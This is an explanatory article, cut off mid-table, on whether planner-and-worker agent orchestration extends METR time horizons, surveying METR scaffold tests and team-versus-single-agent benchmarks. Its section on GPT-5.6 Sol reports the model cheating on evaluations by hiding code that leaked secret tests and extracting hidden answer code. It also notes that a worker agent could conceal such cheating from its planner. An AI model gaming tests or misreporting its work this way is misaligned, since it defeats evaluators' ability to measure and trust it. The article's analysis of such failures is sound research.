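# Does hierarchical agent orchestration extend the length of tasks AI systems can complete?

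## What a time horizon measures, and how orchestration could lengthen it

In hierarchical agent orchestration, some AI agents divide a job into tasks and assign them to other agents, which carry them out. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and takes the next action. Orchestration more generally means dividing a job among several agents and combining their work.

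Does hierarchical orchestration let a system finish longer tasks than the same model working alone? The best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and mostly cover agents working alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, and noted that many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. If twenty copies of a model under a planner can finish work that one copy cannot, a limit measured on one agent is too low for anyone who can afford twenty. If they cannot, a week-long run by many agents mainly reflects a large budget rather than an ability to finish longer tasks.

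### Agents and the limits of their memory

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" by some developers), passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a record of the run and determines when the run ends. A time horizon therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. The choice of scaffold may not matter much, however. According to a forum comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones, Codex and Claude Code.

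The model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the scaffold sends it the record so far. That record has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Suppose an agent is moving a museum's catalogue from an old database to a new one. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the record, it will reach 800,000 tokens after 400 steps, which is more than some models can accept.

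The usual remedy is compaction, where the scaffold has the model summarise the earlier part of the record, replaces that part with the summary, and lets the agent continue. A more drastic remedy is a context reset, where a fresh agent starts from written notes without seeing the old record. Both remedies discard most of the detail in the record.

Context loss is an agent's failure to use information it had earlier. Suppose the museum agent finds at step 30 that entries from before 1985 give sizes in inches. The summary written at step 200 includes only that the agent "checked the size fields". At step 310, the agent writes a conversion that treats every size as centimetres. Bad summarising caused the loss here, but a model can also overlook a fact that is still in a long record.

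Plan drift is a gradual departure from the original goal or plan. For example, the museum agent finds a failing check, repairs the checking script, rewrites it, and then extends it to cases nobody asked about, while half the catalogue is still in the old database. Each step makes sense given the one before. Drift can happen even when the original instructions are still in the context window, so a larger window would not necessarily prevent it.

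It is harder to say how common these failures are. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. In the paper of the same name, Kwa and colleagues also sorted failed runs by hand. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, a model from 2023, but only 2 of 32 by o1, from 2024. Another 16 of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. Those models are long out of date, the samples are small, and the labels included no category for forgetting or drifting. Still, the counts support the idea that long tasks can fail through poor management of the work as well as lack of skill, and a hierarchy might supply better management.

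### From timed experts to a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it in three stages.

METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues give examples that include picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and speeding up a financial testing tool thirtyfold (8 hours). METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very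 slow person does not dominate. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, currently lists six runs per task. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets the success threshold at roughly the level a human expert reached.

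The last stage is to fit a curve. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along a logistic curve (a smooth S-shape) as the logarithm of the human time rises. With a little rearranging, its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer.

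A hypothetical agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has even odds of success on a 2-hour task. Each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 0.55. (In the formula above, β is about 0.87.) At 4 hours the odds are 0.55 to 1, a success rate of about 35%, and at 8 hours the success rate is about 23%. The table compares this agent with a second one that has the same slope and twice the horizon.

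| Human time for the task | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 65% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 23% |

So orchestration that doubled the horizon would raise the success rate on 4-hour tasks from 35% to 50%. Someone watching a few runs could easily miss a change of that size, or see one that wasn't there. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the first agent's horizon on this curve to about 24 minutes, a fifth as long. That is close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in real models.

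An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits the simplest kind of orchestration, which is to run the same task several times and keep the best result. If attempts were independent and a perfect check picked the best one, two attempts at 35% each would succeed 58% of the time, and the invented agent's horizon would rise from 2 hours to about 5 and a half. But repeating a task that the agent fails every time adds nothing, so orchestration can help there only by changing how the agents do the work.

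Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, with confidence intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the same model's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which it had done very well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually vary, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons, however,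 changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Doubling a time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. If orchestration triples a weak model's horizon, the improvement may be smaller than it sounds.

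Some of this uncertainty cancels in a comparison between one agent and a team. If the same model does the same tasks under both arrangements, an unusually easy task or an inaccurate human completion time affects both results. METR (2026), in a separate note on the measure's limitations, makes this point about comparisons between models, though it says only that the error bars become "a bit smaller". The formula does not require a single agent, so METR's method could also give a planner and its workers a joint time horizon by treating them as one more scaffold.

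### Three claims to keep apart

According to METR's page of results, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work before it breaks down. An agent could work for a week on a 1-hour task and still fail. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people do, so an 8-hour task might take an agent one hour. This is partly because agents can often write a program in one go where a person would write it bit by bit.

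It also matters what counts as one task. METR considers a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could each take one problem without needing to know what the others had found. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, described a similar intuition in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Rein said that with expertise factored out, task length should track something like the number of actions a task requires, but called the idea hard to pin down.

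It follows that "this system handles long tasks" can be any of three claims.

One is that the system runs for longer, as measured by elapsed time or number of steps. A scaffold can achieve this with only compaction and an instruction to keep going. Long tasks often require longer runs, but the length of a run doesn't show whether the work was any good.

Orchestration can also let a system get through more work in parallel. Ten agents that each convert one-tenth of the museum's catalogue may finish in a tenth of the time. That can be worth a great deal of money, but by METR's rule it doesn't change the time horizon, because no agent has done anything harder than before.

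Orchestration would count as lengthening the time horizon if the system succeeded at tasks that are long because each step depends on earlier ones. Supporting that claim requires a task that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, that a single agent usually fails, and that a team of agents using the same model completes more often.

The word "trivially" in METR's rule is hard to apply because real projects fall between the thousand mathematics problems and the tangled debugging job. Different people can write the parts of a large program separately, but only after someone has decided what the parts are and how they fit together, and that decision may be the hardest part of the project. If a planner agent divides the work well, the team has done something that a single worker could not, even if each worker's piece took no more than an hour's worth of skill. If a person, an existing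 standard or a test suite had already divided the work, much of the credit belongs to that earlier division. So who or what divided the work matters as much as the size of the finished product.

METR's tasks also leave out some of what a long project involves. They are all self-contained and none includes an exchange with a person along the way, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), partly fills this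 gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models still did worse where success depended on judgment than they did at coding. A gain from orchestration on work that a program can check may not carry over to other work.

### Planners and workers

The basic hierarchy has two tiers, a planner and its workers. The planner receives the goal, looks over the material, and divides the job into tasks, each with a description and a test of when it is finished. For each task it starts a worker, an agent that does only that task, in its own context window. (An agent that another agent starts for one piece of work is also called a subagent.) The worker then leaves a handoff, a report for whichever agent continues. The planner reads the handoffs, revises the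 plan, and sets the next tasks until it judges the goal met. On a large job, the planner may start other planners, each with a branch of the work, forming a tree. Agents may also record findings and claim tasks in shared files, which serve as a shared memory. Many agents working on one project at once are called a swarm, which may have no planner.

In the museum example, eight workers might take 50 steps each, and no worker's record would exceed 100,000 tokens. The planner reads eight reports of perhaps 1,000 tokens each, so its record holds the goal, the plan and 8,000 tokens of results, compared with 800,000 tokens for the lone agent. The most direct argument for a hierarchy is that it shortens each agent's record in this way. Workers have less to overlook and seldom need compaction, and the planner is less likely to get sidetracked by the failing script because it never works on it.

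Separate agents also make independent checks possible. An agent that has worked for hours has a record full of reasons to believe its work is correct. A fresh agent, given only the requirements and the result, might catch the premature submissions that accounted for half of o1's failures. However, the checker is usually the same model as the builder and will miss some of the same errors. A test oracle, which automatically checks whether the work is correct, doesn't have that weakness. But someone has to write the oracle first, and a single agent can use it too.

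Orchestration could also help by making workers replaceable. When a lone agent gets stuck or fills its record with mistaken beliefs, the whole run may fail. A planner can stop a stuck worker, discard its record and give the task to a new one, losing only that piece of work. Because small chances of error compound over many steps, fixing failures one piece at a time could make a large difference, provided that they are detected.

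One argument against orchestration is that a worker's report is a summary, and it can lose detail just as compaction does. Suppose the worker that moves the oldest part of the catalogue finds measurements in inches but doesn't mention the unit in its report. Neither the planner nor the worker that builds the search page will then have that information, whereas a single agent might have retained it. The hierarchy replaces one long memory with many short ones, so whether it helps depends on how well the agents judge what information others will need.

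Workers can also make conflicting decisions. One worker identifies each object by a running number, while another uses the museum's own inventory code. Both choices are reasonable and each half of the catalogue passes its own tests, but the halves do not fit together. A good planner would have settled this in advance, but on an unfamiliar job many such questions emerge only during the work, when several workers may already have built on different answers.

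This matters most for the tasks that the time horizon is meant to capture. In METR's debugging example, each step makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried, so the task can't be divided cleanly. A planner can still assign each worker one possible cause to investigate, but it has to keep track of how the findings fit together, and its record grows much as a single agent's would. Hierarchy should therefore help most on tasks that divide well, where success is also the weakest evidence of a longer horizon.

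Orchestration can cost more or less than using a single agent. Since the scaffold sends the whole record at each step, the amount of text a model reads grows with the square of the number of steps. Without compaction, the lone museum agent would read about 160 million tokens over its 400 steps, while eight workers with 50 steps each would read about 20 million in total. Compaction and model providers' discounts on recently processed text narrow the difference in cost. The team also needs tokens for planning, checking, familiarizing each worker with the same database, and any repeated work. In practice, a team often gets a much larger token budget than the single agent it is compared with. With the same number of tokens, the single agent could have made several attempts or reviewed its own work, and a comparison that does not allow for this measures the effect of using more tokens.

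## METR's test of agents with and without subagents

In February 2026, METR compared one model's time horizons in two scaffolds, one that let it start subagents and one that was a plain loop. METR wanted to answer people who suspected that its published horizons were too low, because AI companies had put far more work into their own software engineering scaffolds than METR had put into its general-purpose ones. Although METR was not asking about orchestration, the test also bears on whether subagents help.

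### Four scaffolds

METR takes most of its measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simpler one, runs in a loop and keeps a single record of everything that happened.

Triframe uses several agents for every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors working in parallel each propose a next action, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, and then the cycle repeats. In the museum example, one actor might propose converting every size in the catalogue at once, while another proposes printing twenty old entries to see what units they use. If the raters prefer the second proposal, the agent discovers the sizes in inches before it converts any of them incorrectly.

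The other two scaffolds are commercial products. OpenAI's Codex is a loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent also works in a loop but can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has tuned its product to its own models.

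Only Claude Code allows a hierarchy of agents. Triframe divides each decision among several agents, which provides second opinions, but it doesn't split the task into smaller pieces for them.

### A tie and a near miss

METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on the same task suite. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

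METR also tried to rule out trivial reasons for the commercial scaffolds' failures. It told the agents how many tokens they had left, and it retried requests that timed out. A researcher read the records of tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's scaffold. The scoring program had sometimes rejected a correct answer because of a stray space or line break, and METR corrected those scores. METR looked for such faults only where the commercial products had done badly, so any bias from this step would favour those products.

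With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A different selection of tasks would have given METR a somewhat different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses bootstrap samples, which are made by drawing at random from the original data. A program draws task families (groups of similar tasks) from the suite until it has as many as before, allowing repeats. Some families appear two or three times, and on average a little over a third don't appear at all. The program then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It fits the curve to the new data, records the horizon, and repeats the procedure many times. METR starts with whole families because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, and treating the tasks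 as unrelated would make the result look more certain than it is.

Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these imitation suites, close to the half one would expect if the subagents and everything else in the product made no difference. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe led in about 85%. By the usual convention, one scaffold would have to lead in about 97.5% for the difference to count as significant, so the result favours Triframe but does not establish that it is better.

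These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold led, but they are little help in judging how large a difference the test could have missed. METR's confidence intervals for a horizon often span a factor of two in each direction. If two such horizons had independent errors, the interval for their ratio would span a factor of about 2.7 in each direction. The errors here are not independent, because both scaffolds were tested on the same tasks, so the true factor is probably smaller. Still, subagents could have lengthened the horizon by 20% or 30% without the test detecting it. METR concludes only that, for these two models, the choice of scaffold does not make "a huge difference".

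### Token budgets and a plan followed too closely

METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 up to 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Claude Code therefore had no advantage from a higher token limit, but a scaffold with subagents may need more tokens to improve performance.

To check, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The score should level off well before the limit if the agent has plenty of tokens, but an agent with too few may submit many answers just before the budget runs out, so that its score is still climbing at the end. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code did not level off as clearly as METR would have liked, so METR measured the horizon again with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the preliminary result barely changed.

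Quadrupling the token budget may have only about doubled the number of steps an agent could take. If METR's count includes the record that the model rereads at each step, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step and never compacts its record can take about 90 steps on 8 million tokens and about 180 on 32 million. The swarms that later built whole programs used far more than 32 million. The rerun makes it unlikely that Claude Code failed to show an advantage only because its budget was slightly too small, but it is weak evidence of what subagents might do with a hundred times as many tokens.

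The researcher who read the records also noticed some characteristic mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code followed a four-step plan it had written. It realised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying something else. METR tentatively suggests that the model likes ticking items off a list and dislikes unticking them. This is the opposite of plan drift, because the agent kept to its plan despite evidence against it. The written plans that planners in a hierarchy depend on can evidently cause failures as well as prevent them. A separate planner might have abandoned the approach more easily because it had done none of the work itself, but only if the worker had reported that the solution was poor.

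In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used up most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it got no information from them. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR thinks both products may be at a disadvantage on its tasks because they were designed for conversation with a person who checks in from time to time.

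### How far the result extends to hierarchies

Only one of the two comparisons, the one with Opus 4.5, compares optional subagents with a plain loop. Even there, the scaffolds differ in much more than subagents. Claude Code also has longer instructions, to-do lists and tuning for Anthropic's models, any of which could have cancelled out a benefit from subagents or hidden a harm. A better experiment would run Claude Code with and without subagents, changing nothing else.

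Subagents were also optional. METR does not report how often Opus 4.5 started one, and the model had little reason to on a task it could comfortably finish alone. It typically used subagents for searching and planning, while the main agent kept doing the work itself. This is a much weaker form of delegation than a planner that assigns every part of a project and never works on the code.

The tasks may have been too short for a hierarchy to help much. According to Cotra, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and agents usually work several times faster than people, so many of the runs that decided the result probably ended within an hour or two. The main argument for a hierarchy is that it keeps each agent's record short, which matters most when a single record would grow far beyond the context window.

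In the GPT-5 comparison, Triframe, the scaffold with more agents, came out ahead of Codex more often than not, which makes it harder to read the whole study as evidence against using several agents. Triframe did this even though it makes several model calls for each action and so could take fewer actions than Codex under the same token limit. In preliminary measurements with Opus 4.5, however, the plain loop did better than Triframe. Perhaps having several agents deliberate over each step helps a model that often picks bad actions and hinders one that doesn't, but this is only a guess based on two models and no significant differences.

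METR had run similar tests before, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds. All of these models date from 2025. Developers have since built support for subagents into their newer systems, and Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two of the newer models working alone and in teams. METR's February test is good evidence that letting a 2025 model call on subagents did not greatly change what it could do on tasks of a few hours. The test did not include dozens of workers, several tiers of planners, or a run lasting days, so it does not show how larger hierarchies perform.

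### The older tasks run out

Repeating the test a few months later would have been harder, because the suite was becoming too easy for new models. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent usually fails them. Cotra points out that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than 8 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

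Because there are so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the results for short ones. METR showed this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

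This could mislead anyone measuring a team of agents. An agent that checks another's work might help mostly by catching slips on easy tasks. On METR's curve, such a team could appear to have a longer 80% horizon but a shorter 50% horizon than the single agent, even though it performs better. A fair comparison would report both horizons, along with the success rates on the tasks.

The human times add further uncertainty for long tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates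 how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

Such errors partly cancel when a team and a single agent do the same tasks. The ceiling is a more serious obstacle, because if orchestration doubled a model's 12-hour horizon, the result would be 24 hours, well into the range where METR doesn't trust its own figures.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

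By June 2026 cheating had become another difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of solving the problem. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

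The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The standard rule put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and METR judged from other benchmarks that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

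METR believes that the scaffold's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds could therefore get different horizons from an equally capable model because one provokes more cheating. To detect cheating by a team of agents, someone would also have to examine every worker's record, since a worker that found the hidden answers might tell its planner only that the tests now pass. This matters for Sol, which has what R&D World describes as an "ultra mode" that gives work to subagents. METR's three figures do not compare that mode with Sol working alone.

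### Longer tasks since November 2026

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues partly raised the ceiling. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

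The new suite covers a wider range but is less precise, because most of its human times are estimates. It also has few tasks that rely heavily on judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff found none of them good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Faisal also cites calculations by the author Ramez Naam from the internal data of two AI companies. Naam calculated that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, was about 9 minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

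The doubling time can be used to convert a gain from orchestration into months of progress. Orchestration that doubled a model's horizon would put it about 3.6 months ahead of the trend for leading models, and a 20% gain would put it about one month ahead. A 20% gain would be hard to detect in a test like METR's, and the next model would soon overtake it.

If Astra could use subagents and older models could not, some of the apparent progress in models in the new figures would be progress in orchestration. Faisal does not report the scaffolds or token budgets used, and does not describe any test comparing a team of agents with a single agent.

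Cotra, who works at METR, has pointed out that agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, and did better on them than a naive reading of their measured time horizons would suggest. Those projects used many agents at once, which might explain the gap. But Cotra also described them as "very well-specified", and a precise specification would help a single agent too.

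## One agent against a team on the same benchmark

METR let a model start subagents but never required it to. Other researchers have made agents divide the work, and compared a team with a single agent built from the same model on the same tasks. The team's effect ranged from nearly doubling the success rate to cutting it by 70%. The interpretation of these results depends largely on whether the single agent could use as much computation as the team, and often it had less.

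### Five arrangements of the same models

The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and MIT. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They kept the tools and task instructions the same and varied how the agents worked together:

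- Single: one agent works in a loop, for up to ten steps.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator gives subtasks to three workers, reads their reports and sets new subtasks, for up to five rounds. This is the basic hierarchy of a planner and workers.
- Decentralised: three agents share and debate their findings over three rounds, with nobody in charge.
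- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Questions that need several web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Email, calendar and other office jobs | 63% | 56% | 62% |
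| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Kim and colleagues read the records of runs to explain the two extremes. On a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and finished without researching the question broadly enough. The centralised team gave regulatory news to one worker, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. None of the workers needed another's results to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

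PlanCraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six pieces of diorite on a grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one worker to find the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary. On these tasks, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

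Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven workflows on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1 and also found that teams did better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others.

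### Unequal budgets

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but their figures suggest that the team had a larger one. The single agent could take ten steps, while three workers could take 45 in total, with three steps each in each of five rounds. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. Their average success rates were almost the same, but the team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens.

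*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of this kind, classifies the Google study's budgets as only approximately matched. It proposes that, when resources are unequal, a team's win should count as evidence for coordination only if the single agent used at least as many resources as the team. If the team fails to win, that counts against coordination whenever the single agent used no more resources than the team.

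By that rule, the PlanCraft losses are more trustworthy than the finance gains. The single agent beat the team at PlanCraft with fewer turns, so matching their budgets is unlikely to have changed the result. On Finance Agent, it is unclear how much of the 28-point gain a single agent could have achieved with the team's budget. Raising its step limit might not have been enough, since it usually stopped before reaching ten steps. A better baseline would have been a single agent that made several attempts and compared them.

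Most of the improvement on finance questions did not require an orchestrator. Three independent agents that did not communicate achieved about 20 points of the 28-point improvement. Decentralised teams reached 61%, only 2 points below the centralised ones.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each arrangement amplified errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. In an independent team, nobody checks a worker's output before it enters the final answer, while an orchestrator can notice when two reports disagree.

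These numbers are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures create. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. The amplification score also did not help to predict success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for their other measurements.

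Agents working alone failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the benchmark or model, compared with 8% for agents under an orchestrator. This is some evidence that a hierarchy can reduce the kind of context loss that made the museum agent treat inches as centimetres. Coordination also brought new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers took direction from both the orchestrator and one another.

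### A planner and an executor on business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison, between a single agent and a planner paired with an executor, using the same model and tools. The single agent worked through a command line to complete tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (accounts, stock and sales). The paper does not match spending between the two setups, but it reports the average cost per task.

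| Platform | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Sonnet 4.6, planner and executor | Opus 4.6 alone | Opus 4.6, planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (330 tasks) | 73.6%, $0.78 | 71.5%, $1.13 | 79.1%, $1.94 | 79.7%, $1.68 |
| GitLab (192 tasks) | 76.5%, $0.28 | 80.8%, $0.36 | 80.2%, $0.50 | 76.1%, $0.63 |
| ERPNext (207 tasks) | 67.6%, $0.46 | 74.4%, $0.68 | 76.8%, $0.72 | 79.7%, $1.72 |
| All | 72.7%, $0.56 | 74.8%, $0.80 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 78.8%, $1.41 |

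With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair had a success rate 2.1 percentage points higher than the single agent and cost 43% more. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the pair cost 16% more and did no better. The 2.1-point gain may be due to chance, since each overall success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The largest gain was on ERPNext with Sonnet, where the pair completed 24 tasks that the single agent had failed. Thirteen of these came from templates labelled hard, whose goals require several dependent subtasks, such as creating a record that refers to one created earlier. The significance of that number depends on how many of the 207 tasks were hard. The net gain was only about 14 tasks, which suggests that the pair also failed about ten tasks that the single agent had completed.

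Still, Bechard and colleagues found a plausible reason for the gains. The planner spent much of its effort examining the system before any agent changed it, and so discovered fields with misleading names. In ERPNext, for example, setting a field called "so_required" to 1 allows invoices without sales orders. An agent that alternates between exploring and acting is more likely to miss this. Opus seems to have explored enough without a separate planner.

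In another experiment in the same work, Bechard and colleagues let a single Sonnet agent keep notes from one task to the next to help it avoid such surprises. Success rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. The average gain, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 3.5 points, and the average cost fell from $0.56 to about $0.38. The notes raised success more than the planner did, for less than half the price. However, the agent made only one pass through the tasks, in a fixed order, and the notes would help less on a task unlike any before it.

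### A plan that waits for results

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a more elaborate hierarchy and larger gains. At the top, a planner maintains a tree of subtasks and records which ones depend on others. For each subtask that is ready, an orchestrator directs up to three workers at a time. The planner waits for the results a dependent subtask needs before dividing it, and if the whole plan fails, the planner can build a new one from the evidence collected so far.

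To answer one question, the system had to find the year a radio station first broadcast. It first had to work out which author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement had written a children's book in 2015, and then trace that author's father's radio programme. The planner had workers identify the supplement's four authors, and only then created a task to check which of them had written the book. If it had made the whole plan in advance, the workers would have had to search for matching children's authors without knowing those names.

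Deng and colleagues ran four systems on the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ReAct and DeepSeek Harness are single agents. Agent Team already has a simple hierarchy, in which a main agent sends out subagents, so the fourth system, HTN-Orchestrate, in effect adds another tier.

| Benchmark | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
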